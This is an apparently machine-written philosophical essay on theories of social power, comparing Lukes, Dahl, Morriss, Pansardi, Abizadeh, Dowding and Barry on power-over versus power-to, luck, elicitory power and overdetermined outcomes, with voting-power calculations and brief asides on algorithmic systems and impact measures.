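Lazar's account of power draws on both Dahl and Lukes, and he applies it to the computer systems through which people now deal with one another. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes (their beliefs and desires). A search engine can ruin a shop by ranking it lower, which affects the owner's prospects. A news recommender can influence what readers believe. Lazar says that in most cases the people who design or deploy the system have the power.

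Power can affect people's options as well as their conduct, interests and reasons. Meta put a boundary around each user's figure in its virtual world so that others could not grope it. A rule against groping would have left people able to do it and risk a penalty, but the boundary removes the option. Most users would never have groped anyone, so the boundary does not change their conduct and Dahl's subtraction gives zero for them. Lazar still counts the boundary as an exercise of power over users, because Meta has decided what they can do to one another. Most people would call it a good use of that power.

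Lazar proposes to judge the extent of power by its degree (how large and reliable the effects on a person are), its scope (how much of the person's life they cover) and its concentration (how many people the same agent has power over). Small effects on many people can add up. Suppose ten million voters each have a 50 per cent chance of voting for either of two parties, and a social media company can raise each voter's chance of choosing the first party to 50.2 per cent. For a single voter, M is only 0.002. But the first party can expect to take 20,000 votes from the second, which makes its victory almost certain if the voters decide independently. Measured in the same way, the company's power over the outcome of the election is close to 0.5, because it can raise the first party's chance of winning from 50 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

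Lazar also allows that a computer system might itself have power. He thinks this is very likely if the system can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise and is not under another agent's effective control. Unlike Forst, he does not think power requires an intention to influence anyone in particular. The people who tune a search engine have power over what the public learns even if they do not want to change anybody's behaviour.

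Lazar describes power-over as a relation in which A can significantly affect B "but not vice versa". That last condition seems too strict. An employer and a strong trade union can each seriously damage the other, and it would be odd to conclude that neither has power over the other. It would be better to say that each has power over the other and to ask whether their power is equal.

### Lukes changes his definition

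By 2005, Lukes considered his original definition "entirely unsatisfactory in several respects". It described the exercise of power instead of the capacity to exercise it. It considered only power over others and assumed that such power always harms them. It also assumed that a person's own interests never conflict with each other, and it treated power as a relation between only two parties. He concluded that he had been defining one kind of power, the ability to secure people's compliance with their own domination.

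Lukes redefined power in social life as agents' abilities to bring about significant effects by furthering their own interests, affecting the interests of others for better or worse, or both. A castaway who can build himself a shelter has power under this definition, because the shelter furthers his own interests. Lukes also borrowed two Latin terms from the philosopher Spinoza. *Potentia* is the power of anything in nature to exist and act. *Potestas* is having someone in your power. Lukes now described *potestas* as the ability to bring about a particular range of outcomes by constraining other people's choices and so securing their compliance, which made power-over a kind of power-to.

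Baldwin reads Lukes's new definition as requiring that power always benefit the person who has it, and objects that such a definition can't make sense of Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union. The criticism seems unfair. Under Lukes's wording, an agent can have power just by affecting other people's interests, and he says only that we *normally* assume that power serves the powerful. He also mentions an argument that the financial power of the United States can end up harming the country itself.

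Despite these concessions, Lukes kept much of the 1974 essay. He still thought that the powerful can secure people's consent by shaping what they want, and that judgements about power depend on contestable moral and political views. Although he no longer used interests to decide whether something is power, he used them to judge how much power an agent has, by comparing how far agents can affect what matters in people's lives.

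This concedes that the ability to effect outcomes is the fundamental one, as the outcome analysis holds. Comparing amounts of power doesn't clearly help the affecting analysis, because Morriss also held that people are more powerful the more important the results they can obtain, and those results can matter to the agent alone, as the castaway's shelter does. Lukes can still defend his choice of subject. Domination is only one kind of power, but he has good reasons to spend a book on it.

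Lukes conceded less about what it takes to effect an outcome. He now writes of bringing about effects, but he includes some unintended ones, provided that they were foreseeable. For example, he says pollsters can influence elections without meaning to. Suppose a poll leads voters to abandon a third candidate, and this decides the contest between the other two, though the pollster did not care who won. Lukes could count this as power, while Morriss would call it influence.

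## Whether either kind of power reduces to the other

When Lukes came to treat power-over as a kind of power-to, he accepted the conclusion of a short argument:

1. Someone who has power over B can get B to do or undergo something.
2. B's doing or undergoing that thing is an outcome.
3. So someone who has power over B can bring about an outcome, and an ability to bring about outcomes is power-to.

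Abizadeh notes that defenders of the outcome analysis frequently argue that power-over is merely a kind of power-to. For example, a manager who can get an employee to stay late can bring about an outcome, namely that the employee stays late. Their opponents often argue that all the power-to that matters in society reduces to power-over. Each claim needs its own argument, because refuting one does not establish the other.

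### Power over people as a power to bring about outcomes

The first premise doesn't imply that everyone who can get a person to do something has power over that person. A tourist can get a passer-by to tell him the time, but it would be odd to say that he has power over her. This example is consistent with the argument, which concerns only those who do have power over others. But anyone who calls power-over a kind of power-to should be able to explain how it differs from the tourist's ability, and the argument doesn't include such an explanation.

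A definition by the feminist philosopher Amy Allen casts more doubt on the premise. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* adopts a version of her taxonomy, in which power-over is the ability to constrain other people's choices, "intentionally or unintentionally", so that those people act in ways they otherwise would not. Power-to is the ability to act consciously to bring about desired outcomes. (Allen's third category, power-with, covers what people can achieve together.) Suppose a factory owner moves the start of the shift to six in the morning to save on electricity, and several parents who can't find childcare at that hour resign. He has constrained their choices but didn't want them to resign, so this looks like power-over that is not power-to.

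Defenders of the outcome analysis have a good reply. The owner could have used his ability to set the hours to get rid of the parents if he had wanted to. His power over them is this ability, which he had before he changed anything, and the resignations are an unplanned effect of using it. The reply does not work for someone who could never have produced the effect on purpose, such as a diner whose chance remark starts a rumour that empties a restaurant. But few people would say that the diner had power over the other customers.

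The second premise is compatible with the employee's staying late being his own action. The manager can bring it about that he stays late without performing that action herself, just as a general can bring about the capture of a town without going near it.

A more serious worry is that describing only the outcome leaves out how it came about. The employee may stay late because the manager ordered him to, because she convinced him that the work was urgent, or because she locked the door. Gilabert responds with Amartya Sen's distinction between a "culmination" outcome, which is only the final result, and a "comprehensive" outcome, which includes the process that led to it. In these terms, the manager can bring about the comprehensive outcome that the employee stays late on her orders. Gilabert points out that people often care about the process for its own sake. They may want a union or a party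 to run itself democratically even if it would get more done otherwise.

This keeps the premise true, but it also makes the relation between the manager and the employee part of the description of the outcome. The argument therefore shows that power-over is a kind of power-to, but not that anyone could describe power-over without mentioning relations between people. Similarly, every violin concerto is a piece of music, but nobody could explain what makes it a violin concerto without mentioning violins.

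Gilabert's definition includes both an outcome and what the agent produces it through, which can be a boulder, another person or the agent himself. In this sense, a man who hides behind a hostage has power over her, even though she doesn't have to decide anything, and a man who makes himself get up at five has power over himself. The definition is compatible with everything that defenders of the affecting analysis want to say about the hostage, but it doesn't treat her as more important than the boulder, which they think a theory of power should do.

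Pitkin and Wartenberg would reject the whole argument, because they thought that "power to" and "power over" mean different things. According to Pitkin, a man's power over others is relational, but his power to do something need not be, since he may be able to do it alone. She is right about the meanings, but one thing can be a species of another even if the words for them differ in meaning. "Father" is a relational word and "man" is not, yet every father is a man. Pitkin could answer that a relation and an ability are different sorts of thing, so neither could be a species of the other. But some dispositions are relational. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs, which is a fact about both what chocolate can do and its relation to dogs.

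A subtler objection draws on Allen's taxonomy, whose three categories *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* describes as interrelated facets of power that presuppose one another. Someone who believes this can accept every step of the argument and still deny that power-to is the more basic notion, perhaps because people learn to do most things under the direction of parents and teachers. But how people acquire abilities is a different question from what it is to have one, which is the question the argument addresses.

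Morriss posed a puzzle that gives a more practical reason for describing power in terms of outcomes. B and C are each selling a car for £10,000. A buyer with £10,000 can buy either car but not both, while a buyer with £20,000 can buy both. A list of the outcomes each buyer can bring about shows this difference, because only the second can own both cars. But a list of the people each buyer has power over would be the same for both, because either buyer can get B to hand over a car, and either can get C to do so. Morriss asked what the first buyer's power over B would then amount to.

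A defender of the affecting analysis can reply that the richer buyer also has power over B and C as a pair. But to explain that power, the defender has to say what the buyer can get the pair to do together, which means specifying an outcome. Powers over the same people also don't always combine in the same way. A gunman with one bullet and two captives can shoot either captive but not both. He may still be able to make both lie on the floor, since neither wants to be the one he shoots.

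### Changing people's choices as a means and as a by-product

Dowding's definitions make social power a kind of outcome power. His *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991) applied rational choice theory, which explains social events by the choices people make in pursuit of their aims, to the question of who has power. He defined outcome power as an actor's ability "to bring about or help bring about outcomes" (quoted in Lukes and Haglund's *Power and Luck*, 2005). He defined social power as the ability "deliberately to change the incentive structure of another actor or actors" in order to bring about outcomes. A person's incentive structure is the set of costs and benefits attached to each of their options, and Dowding listed threats, offers, commands and providing information among the ways to change it. Since social power is an ability to bring about outcomes by changing others' incentives,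 anyone who has it also has outcome power.

Almost anything a person does in a crowded society changes someone else's incentives, so Dowding needs a way to distinguish social power from outcome power alone. He counts an act as an exercise of social power if changing other people's choices is the means to the outcome, and as an exercise of outcome power alone if those changes are a by-product.

A farmer who dams a stream can illustrate the criterion. In one version of the story, he wants water for his crops. The dam leaves his neighbour downstream with less, and the neighbour now has a reason to sell up that he didn't have before. In another version, the farmer wants the neighbour's land and builds the dam so that the neighbour will sell it. The dam and the neighbour's losses are the same in both versions. To tell which kind of power the farmer is exercising, one can ask what would happen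 if the neighbour took no notice of the dam. The farmer who wants water would still have it, but the farmer who wants the land would have failed. (The same question would distinguish a robot that blocks a door while tidying a storeroom from one that blocks it to keep somebody in.)

The criterion is relative to an outcome. Suppose a supermarket attracts customers with low prices, and the corner shop across the road closes as a result. The supermarket exercises social power over its customers with respect to selling groceries, because it sells them by changing the customers' incentives. The shop's closure is a by-product with respect to that outcome, even though the shopkeeper loses a livelihood and the customers only save some money. The criterion is not meant to measure how much anyone loses, so finding out whose lives the supermarket can upset also requires looking at its by-products.

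It also classifies exercises of power better than it classifies abilities. The farmer who wants only water could have used the dam to put pressure on his neighbour, so he has the ability Dowding calls social power, whatever his reason for building it. Anyone who knows that an action will change other people's choices, and could perform it for that reason, already has social power over them.

Physical force falls outside social power. When a dictator's guards throw a dissident into a cell, he ends up there whatever his incentives are. Under Dowding's definitions this is outcome power, with the dissident's body as the thing moved, although it is also power-over. Dowding's social power is therefore only one part of power-over, and proving that it is a kind of outcome power would not prove the same of the rest. Physical force is not a counterexample, however, because putting a man in a cell clearly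 brings about an outcome.

Lukes and Haglund object to the word "deliberately". They argue that powerful actors often make it harder for others to organise without any strategy to do so. For example, they say that corporate sponsorship of American public television and radio weakens coverage of issues that might stir an audience, though that may not be its purpose, and that groups that needed the coverage then fail to mobilise. Dowding would attribute some such advantages to luck instead of power. Lukes and Haglund reply that an analyst who looks only at the group's own difficulties has not asked how far the sponsors' power explains them.

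Abizadeh counts even some regretted by-products as exercises of power, including power over people. For example, a lieutenant unintentionally causes his subordinates to adopt his outlook, and regrets it because he would have liked to hear other views. Abizadeh allows that the lieutenant may still be exercising power in changing their minds, provided that he favours the consequences as a whole and his own exercise of power over his subordinates. Dowding's definition doesn't count this as social power, because the lieutenant didn't set out to change their minds in order to achieve something else. Most people would probably say that he influenced his men whether he liked it or not, but would be less sure that he had power over them.

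### Crusoe, John and the prime minister

In *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, the political theorist Pamela Pansardi (2011) argues that, at least in society, power-to and power-over are two aspects of a single concept of social power, because power-to itself refers to social relations. She writes that the two phrases "refer to the same social facts" (quoted in *Conversation analysis and power*), since both consist in changing someone else's incentive structure and obtaining a specific outcome. Dowding used changes in incentives to separate social power from the rest of outcome power, but Pansardi finds such changes in both power-to and power-over.

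Pansardi's first case is Robinson Crusoe, who can build a hut alone on his island. She holds that he has an ability but not power, because "power", as social and political theorists use the word, implies a relation to other people. This resembles Foucault's distinction between power and mere capacity. By itself, Pansardi's claim is a decision about how to use a word, and she needs her later cases to justify it.

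In the next case, Friday is on the island and opposes the hut. Crusoe is as strong and skilful as before, but he can now finish the hut only if he can stop Friday from interfering, whether by fighting, threatening or paying him. His power to build therefore depends on his power over Friday.

The case is convincing because Friday objects. If he were asleep on the far side of the island or liked the idea of a hut, Crusoe could build without getting him to do anything. Crusoe would still succeed only because Friday doesn't interfere, but that is no more an exercise of power over Friday than over the weather. Pansardi's conclusion covers the sleeping Friday only if Crusoe has power over him just by being able to deal with him if he woke up and objected. Crusoe might have that ability, or he might succeed only because Friday stays asleep.

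John can build a house in England only because other people stay off the land, which they do partly because the law would punish them for trespassing. He depends on them even though nobody fights him for the site and he may never speak to the neighbours. This case is more important than Friday's because it extends the argument to people who seem to be acting entirely on their own. Abizadeh agrees that such power depends on other people. He remarks that in a social setting even the power to lift boulders depends partly on others not being disposed to prevent it, for example because of the property regime.

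It is less clear that John has power over these people. He did not write the law of trespass, and the police and courts enforce it. He can call on them if someone parks a caravan on his plot, which gives him some power over intruders. But most of his neighbours stay off the plot because the state has power over them, or because they don't want to use his land. So John's power to build requires a great deal of order among other people, and some of that order consists of power that someone else has over them.

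Pansardi also considers a person with enough money to buy a car. On her account, the buyer's power to get the car consists in being able to change the dealer's incentives, since the dealer gives up the car only for the money. Dowding's list includes offers, which supports her account. By the same reasoning, every customer who buys a loaf of bread would have a little power over the baker.

Her last case, the prime minister who can dissolve parliament, comes from her opponent Morriss, who used it to show that people talk about political power mainly as power *to* do something. But dissolving parliament removes several hundred members from their seats and obliges them to face the voters, so the case could equally be an example of power *over* them.

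A dissolution of parliament also differs from John's house in a way that supports Pansardi. The house would still be a house if all his neighbours vanished, but a dissolution consists in other people treating parliament as dissolved. If the clerks, the members and the electoral officials all carried on as usual, parliament would not be dissolved, whatever the prime minister had announced. The British parliament took this power away from prime ministers by statute in 2011 and gave it back in 2022, and neither change required any change in the prime ministers themselves. Powers of this sort, which include most of the powers of office, cannot be described as powers without mentioning other people.

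### Morriss's reply and Pansardi's rejoinder

Morriss agreed with much of this. He thought Pansardi's point about interdependence was important and that people need reminding of it. He complained that followers of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick systematically overlook it, as did an Irish property developer who argued that the state couldn't seize his palatial house in part payment of his debts because he had built it himself.

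He also found the point in Adrian Mitchell's novel *Man Friday* (1975). Back among his own people, Friday reports that England is much colder than their island, but people there can live indoors only if they can pay someone. The tribe's doctor asks if the English are too foolish to build their own huts. Friday had asked Crusoe the same thing and learned that the land belongs to "the lords of the land". The islanders, who have no private property in land, think this is ridiculous.

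But Morriss held that this point is about how societies work and doesn't change the concept of power. What John is able to do depends on his neighbours and the law, just as what a runner is able to do depends on oxygen. Someone who discovered that running requires oxygen would learn something important about runners but would have no reason to redefine the ability to run.

The story of the islanders supports him. The doctor is puzzled because English people can't do something that he and his neighbours can. His comparison requires that the islanders have the same power to build a hut that the landless English lack. If the power to build were one thing for Crusoe when he was alone and another for John in England, Friday's arrival couldn't take away a power that Crusoe had before. We would have to say that Crusoe lost an ability and that John lacks a power, which makes it harder to see that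 they have the same problem.

The prime minister is a harder case for Morriss than the runner, because other people's compliance is part of a dissolution, whereas oxygen is only something a runner needs in order to run. Morriss can still say that the prime minister is able to bring about an outcome, the dissolution, but he can't say that this outcome only happens to involve other people. The reduction of power-over to power-to doesn't require that claim, since its second premise explicitly allows outcomes that consist in what people do.

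Morriss also argued for a narrower understanding of power-over than Pansardi's. "Over" is a metaphor of height, which suggests that one person stands above another. Research has found similar links between power and vertical images in German, French and Russian, although Morriss was concerned only with English. A customer who pays the listed price for a car is not above the dealer in any obvious sense. The customer also hasn't changed the dealer's incentives the way a highway robber changes a traveller's, because the dealer was already willing to sell to anyone at that price. Morriss admitted that a good haggler might be a little like the robber, but he assumed that professional dealers have a price below which they will not sell.

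Morriss is more convincing about the metaphor than about the incentives. A dealer with no customers can't turn the car into money, and a customer with cash makes that possible. This surely changes the costs and benefits of the dealer's options, even if he has hoped for such a customer all week. Morriss could better argue that changing someone's incentives isn't enough for power over them. The change might also have to leave the person with little choice, or let one party dictate terms. A family with one spare room to let in a city short of housing may be able to dictate terms to a desperate tenant, although they too are only making an offer. Morriss concluded that people need a richer vocabulary for power in human interactions than these two phrases provide.

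In her rejoinder, Pansardi gave further reasons to think that a relational interpretation best captures how people use the concept in social and political theorising. She also answered Morriss's complaint that she had not defined power-over precisely. She said she was comparing two groups of definitions at a more abstract level, which did not require her to engage with any particular definition.

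Her claim is hard to assess because she leaves power-over undefined. If power-over includes every ability to change someone's incentives, then buying a car is a case of it, and most power-to in society plausibly involves some power-over. But the claim then has little to do with domination, which is what interested Lukes about power-over. If power-over requires one party to stand above the other, the buyer has the power to get the car without having any power over the dealer, so power-to does not reduce to power-over.

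The appeal to social and political theorising also narrows the dispute. Morriss wanted to know what power is, and a good answer should cover Crusoe before Friday appears. A theorist of society can reasonably ignore Crusoe, as Dahl ignored power over animals and objects, but this doesn't show that Crusoe has no power. *Power* (2024), a later survey chapter by Morriss and Pansardi, treats power-to and power-over under one heading and "being in another's power" under another. This fits Morriss's suggestion that two phrases were too few.

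### With assistance, despite resistance

In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh argues that the view that all social power is power-over is a mistake that goes back to Max Weber, whose definition of power includes overcoming resistance. The view follows from two premises, that social power always has to overcome resistance and that overcoming someone's resistance is the same as having power over that person. Abizadeh rejects both.

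Someone can overcome another person's resistance without having power over them. Suppose a homeowner builds an extension despite a neighbour who writes to the council, puts up posters and loses. The homeowner has overcome the neighbour's resistance without getting her to do anything, and she goes on objecting afterwards. Power over someone also doesn't require resistance. A lifeguard has power over swimmers even if they are glad to come in and never think of resisting.

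Social power doesn't always involve resistance, either. Abizadeh credits Hannah Arendt with drawing attention to the opposite relation, assistance. He distinguishes three ways people can exercise power together. The first is joint intentional action, as when neighbours put up a barn. The second is strategic coordination, in which each person considers what the others are likely to do, as when supporters of two small parties both back the candidate with the better chance. The third is non-strategic coordination, as when voters who never think about each other elect the candidate they all happen to like.

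This is why his formula for social power, the one Kolodny criticises, mentions both assistance and resistance. Abizadeh calls it a four-variable analysis, the variables being the agent, the outcomes, those who assist and those who resist, if any. The structural context sets the bounds. Pansardi's cases can be filled in roughly as follows:

| Agent | Outcome | Who assists | Who resists |
|---|---|---|---|
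| Crusoe, with Friday opposed | A hut stands on the island | Nobody | Friday |
| John in England | A house stands on his plot | Officials who uphold his title | Nobody |
| The car buyer | The buyer owns the car | The dealer | Nobody |
| The prime minister | Parliament ends and an election follows | Officials who run the election | Members who want to keep their seats |

Under the formula, the dealer's assistance in getting the car is enough to make the buyer's power social, so there is no need to decide whether the buyer has power over the dealer. Most of what John depends on, including the law of property and his neighbours' habit of obeying it, goes into the context. The analysis is therefore consistent with everything Pansardi says about interdependence, without counting it as power over anyone. Of the four, only Crusoe has to defeat an opponent single-handed, which suggests that the island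 is a poor model for power in general.

Abizadeh points out that power-over and power-with can also support each other. A union's members may gain power over an employer by acting together. A general's power over his soldiers may enable them to act together, so an army can involve both kinds of power.

The analysis gives good reason to reject the claim that all social power is power-over, since cooperation is too common and too effective to count as a marginal case. It also fits the opposite argument, that power-over is a form of power-to, because an agent's power over B can be described as the ability to bring about an outcome involving what B does or what happens to B.

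The effecting analysis accounts less well for people who neither assist nor resist. The employee who hasn't heard about the cut to her pension can't oppose it, and she does nothing to help. On this analysis, the company effects a saving with the assistance of its payroll staff, a description that leaves her out. A defender of the affecting analysis could fairly say that a theory of social power should mention her.

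Kolodny's revision replaces those who resist with those whom the agent affects. The employee is therefore a "patient" of the company's power, whether she would have fought the cut, welcomed it or never noticed. On this definition, power is still a capacity to effect an outcome, as Morriss and Abizadeh hold, but it is *social* power because using it affects other people. Kolodny's "thereby affecting" also covers by-products. The farmer who dams the stream for his crops affects the neighbour just as much as the farmer who dams it to get the land, so the neighbour is a patient of both.

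## Whether power requires acting, intending or making a difference

Most people would judge whether the farmer's dam affected his neighbour by comparing how the neighbour fared with how he would have fared without the dam. Dahl makes a similar comparison when he asks what B would otherwise have done. Defenders of the outcome analysis often rely on such a comparison too. Brian Barry, whom Lukes and Haglund quote, defined power as an individual's "ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction he desires.

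These definitions suggest that a powerful agent acts and that things then turn out differently. Abizadeh argues that an agent can have power without acting intentionally, changing the outcome or even helping to cause it.

### Power and luck

Barry divided a person's chance of getting what they want into two parts. *Luck* is the probability of getting it without trying, and *decisiveness* is the increase in that probability if the person tries. Suppose a café owner wants the council to close her street to cars. The council is 70 per cent likely to do so anyway, and her lobbying would raise that to 80 per cent, so her luck is 0.7 and her decisiveness is 0.1. A garage owner who wants the street kept open has a 30 per cent chance of getting his way if he does nothing and 60 per cent if he lobbies, so his luck and decisiveness are both 0.3. She is more likely to get her way, but his lobbying makes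 more difference. Decisiveness is Dahl's subtraction applied to what an agent wants instead of to what somebody else does.

Decisiveness depends on what other people want at the time, so Barry didn't equate it with power. He held that the more opposition an actor could overcome, the more power it has. As Lukes and Haglund explain, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

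Dowding added the idea of *systematic luck*. In a passage that Lukes and Haglund quote, he argued that the structure of society reliably gives some groups what they want with no effort of their own. His main example was the owners of capital, who keep the economic system they prefer because governments that face regular elections can't risk the disruption of moving to a socialist economy. Dowding allowed that the owners might be powerful as well. Under the test he proposed, they have power if they can respond when somebody challenges their interests, and otherwise they were only lucky. He also warned against the "blame fallacy", which is to infer from some people's powerlessness that other people must be stopping them.

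Lukes and Haglund object that talk of luck hides power. Winning a lottery once is luck, they argue, but chance can't explain why the same group does well year after year. They also complain that Dowding ignores history. A social position may look accidental if we consider only the present, even though people used power to create it and still use power to maintain it. Capitalists have less power in countries with a social democratic history, such as those of Scandinavia, which Lukes and Haglund attribute to political choices.

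The complaint about chance is partly about wording. Dowding admitted that "systematic luck" sounds odd, but he meant by it something predictable that the structure of society explains. The historical argument is better, but it doesn't show that the people who benefit today have any power themselves. A man may own a valuable house because his grandfather defeated a plan for a motorway beside it. He benefits from his grandfather's power, but he might be unable to stop a motorway now.

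Lukes and Haglund are more persuasive when they point out that capitalists constrain politicians simply by doing business. A government's chances of re-election depend heavily on whether firms invest, so ministers have to consider how firms will react even if no firm ever contacts them. Barry agreed, although he had originally drawn the distinction between power and luck. In *Capitalists Rule Ok?*, Barry (2002) argued that if voters have power over politicians and consumers have power over producers, then those who own or control capital must have power over government. Consumers can ruin a bakery by buying their bread elsewhere, even if none of them intends to. When Dowding disagreed, Barry (2003) replied in *Capitalists Rule. OK?* that only "ad hoc and arbitrary limitations" on the concept of power could block the conclusion.

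Lukes has since repeated that what Dowding calls luck is likely to be power, and that power can be most effective when it is hardest to observe. If he is right, a test for telling power from luck is even more necessary.

### Getting one's way without acting

Declining to act can be a use of power. Lukes and Haglund give the example of the United States under George W. Bush, which showed its power by not ratifying the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. That was still a decision, whereas Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather who doesn't decide anything. A police officer is building a case against the godfather without his knowledge. The godfather's henchmen know what he would want, so they kill the officer without telling him.

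The godfather got what he wanted without trying, which makes him lucky in Barry's sense. Dahl's measure gives him no power either, because he didn't act. Yet he seems more powerful than a boss who has to plead with or bribe his men. Abizadeh calls what he has *elicitory power*. An agent with this power gets outcomes he favours, and would have got different ones if he had favoured those, but not through his intentional actions. *Structural power*, in Abizadeh's sense, is elicitory power that someone has because of their position in a social structure, such as head of a gang.

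A sceptic might say that the godfather has ordinary power after all, because his men are afraid of what he would do to them. Abizadeh answers with three versions of the case:

- The *vengeful* godfather might well kill men who failed him. But his power would survive the loss of any means of revenge, provided that his men still believed he had it.
- The *figurehead* can't punish anyone, and his men know it. They follow his wishes because a gang needs some way to coordinate, and because they would fall with him if a rival gang brought him down.
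- The *old* godfather is bedridden and has no rivals left. His men have served him for so long that they can't imagine doing anything else.

In another of Abizadeh's examples, most people in a society are attentive to how light-skinned people wish to be treated. A darker-skinned man buys lightening cream to get the same treatment, and it works. He has exercised power, since he acted intentionally and got what he wanted. Abizadeh argues that the man has only imitated, with effort and expense, a power that light-skinned people have without doing anything.

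Not every advantage counts as power on this view, because Abizadeh separates power from mere benefit. Suppose a neighbour happens to splash water on your parched garden. You benefit, but you have power only if what she does depends in some way on what you want, perhaps because your standing in the community makes her eager to please you. Even a systematic benefit need not involve power. A town's water system may reliably supply a resident for her whole life, but it would still supply water if she came to prefer kombucha.

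Barry and Dowding test for power by holding an agent's wants fixed and varying what other people want, while Abizadeh varies what the agent wants. The two tests give different results for the old godfather. If his men stopped caring about his wishes, he could do nothing about it, so Barry and Dowding would call him lucky. But if he had wanted the officer to live, the officer would be alive, so he has power by Abizadeh's test.

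The better test depends on what someone needs to know. A rival planning to turn the henchmen against their boss should use Barry's test, because it would show that the old man couldn't resist. The officer's family, hoping to save his life, should use Abizadeh's, which would show them whose mind they have to change. Barry's own remark that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe seems to support Abizadeh here.

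### Causing an outcome that would have happened anyway

The godfather's wishes made a difference even though his actions did not. Abizadeh also describes cases where an agent's actions help cause a result that would have happened anyway. In one, three assassins have tied up a victim in the boot of a car near a cliff. None of them can push the car over alone, but any two can. All three push, and the victim dies.

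Three assassins kill their victim by pushing a car off a cliff, and each can truthfully say that the victim would have died without his help. If an agent exercises power only by changing the result, none of the three exercised any. That is hard to believe, since together they killed the victim. Philosophers call such an outcome *overdetermined*, because there were more than enough causes to produce it.

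To explain how each assassin contributed, Abizadeh uses a test from the theory of causation in law. Under this test, an action is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. He adds a condition to exclude actions that come too late to have any effect. Any two of the three pushes were sufficient for the death, so there are three sufficient pairs. The first assassin's push belongs to two of these pairs and is necessary in each, because the other push could not have moved the car alone. He is therefore a partial cause of the death.

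The same problem arises for power over people. Suppose three lenders each threaten to call in a loan unless a shopkeeper sells her premises, and any two of the threats would have forced her to sell. Dahl's subtraction gives zero for each lender, although she sold because of what they did. (An AI impact measure that compares an action with doing nothing would likewise give zero to each of three robots that together blocked a door, if any two of them would have blocked it anyway.)

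Voting has the same structure as the car on the cliff. Suppose a committee of three decides by majority, and a motion needs two votes to pass. The effect of one member's vote depends on the other two:

| Votes of the other two | Result if she votes yes | Result if she votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | Passes | Passes |
| Yes, no | Passes | Fails |
| No, yes | Passes | Fails |
| No, no | Fails | Fails |

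Her vote decides the result in two of the four rows. If all four are equally likely, her probability of being decisive is 1/2. This is her score on the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, a standard measure of voting power. If she wants the motion to pass, it has a 3/4 chance of passing with her vote and a 1/4 chance if she stays at home. In Barry's terms, her luck is 1/4 and her decisiveness is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, the same as her Penrose–Banzhaf score.

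Now suppose all three vote yes. Each of them is then in the top row, where no single vote changes the result. They still have voting power, because the figure of 1/2 describes what a member can do across all the ways the others might vote, and both voting yes is only one of these. Similarly, a locksmith who finds the door already open can still pick locks, even though she makes no difference that day. In Morriss's terms, the rules give each member an ability to settle motions, but when the other two vote yes, a member lacks the ableness to defeat this one.

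Whether each member *exercised* power in the unanimous vote is a separate question. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021) argue in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* that each did, because each helped to cause the result. To measure how much, they imagine that one of the three had voted no. This could happen in three ways, and in each the motion still passes by two votes to one. A given member is decisive in the two cases where she still votes yes, so her efficacy in the unanimous vote is 2/3.

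The same calculation extends to all eight ways the three members can vote. A given member has an efficacy of 2/3 in the two unanimous votes, 1 in the four where she is on the winning side of a two-to-one split, and 0 in the two where she loses. Her average is (2 × 2/3 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 8 = 2/3. This is higher than her 1/2 chance of being decisive because it also counts the unanimous votes, in which she contributed without being needed.

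Some philosophers would say that the three members caused the result as a group but not individually. Abizadeh and Vetta find it implausible that a group could cause something if none of its members played any causal role. That seems right, and it is compatible with saying that only the group made a difference. If all three had voted no, the motion would have failed.

### Ensuring an outcome without causing it

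Abizadeh's most controversial claim is that an agent can have and use power over an outcome that somebody else causes. In one case, an assassin knows that a rival means to kill the same victim by three in the morning. The assassin doubts that the rival can do it, so he keeps watch, intending to shoot if the victim is still alive at three. The rival succeeds, and the assassin doesn't shoot. Abizadeh says that the assassin didn't cause the death but did effect it, because he made sure that it would happen.

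Morriss made a similar point about the gardener with the rain machine, who has the power to ensure rain even on days when it would rain anyway. It is easy to agree that the watcher had the power to ensure the death, but harder to agree that he accomplished it. Abizadeh replies that although the watcher couldn't ensure that he himself would be the killer, he only wanted the victim dead, and he acted on a plan that guaranteed it. Many people will still feel that it was the rival who accomplished the death.

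According to Abizadeh, elicitory power can also be noncausal. His example is a small business owner whose family responsibilities tie him to one place. The government keeps corporate taxes low because hundreds of other small owners would leave if it raised them. This man would stay whatever the rate, so neither his actions nor his wishes influence the policy. Abizadeh still credits him with structural power, because taxes vary with what he wants. If small businesses came to need a better-educated workforce, their owners would all prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise taxes to keep the mobile owners from leaving.

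*Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny, 2023) gives a good reason to reject this example. The paper criticises Abizadeh's earlier claim that belonging to a lasting majority gives an individual voter more power. It describes a man called Jones who prays for rain whenever the newspaper forecasts it, and only then. Rain usually follows his prayers and rarely comes without them, but he has no power over the weather. To see why, we can ask what would happen if he prayed on a morning with a dry forecast. It would be a mistake to reason that if he had prayed, the forecast must have been for rain, and so it would have rained. Ingham and Kolodny call this kind of reasoning *backtracking*, because it changes the past to explain the imagined action.

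The claim about the small owner seems to require backtracking. If he alone came to want higher taxes, the rate would stay the same. It rises only if we suppose that whatever changed his mind also changed everybody else's. He therefore looks like a good example of Dowding's systematic luck. The old godfather's wishes do make a difference, because his henchmen would behave differently if his wishes alone changed. The same is true in another of Abizadeh's cases, the owner of a giant corporation whose departure would wreck the local economy. The government keeps taxes low because it knows that he wants them low and would leave if they rose. Lukes and Haglund are right that "luck" is the wrong word for this owner's position, though it is the right word for the small owner's.

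### Harm that nobody intended

Lukes and Haglund ask whether investors exercise power when their decisions put people they don't know out of work. Suppose a fund manager sells a textile mill's bonds while tidying up a portfolio. The mill can no longer borrow, so it closes, and 200 people lose their jobs in a town she has never heard of.

On most versions of the affecting analysis, she exercised power over the workers because she made a large difference to their lives, whatever she intended. Forst's version is an exception, because it requires the other person to respond as the agent intended. On the outcome analysis, she caused or influenced the closure but did not exercise power to bring it about, because she wasn't trying to close the mill and had no view about whether it should survive.

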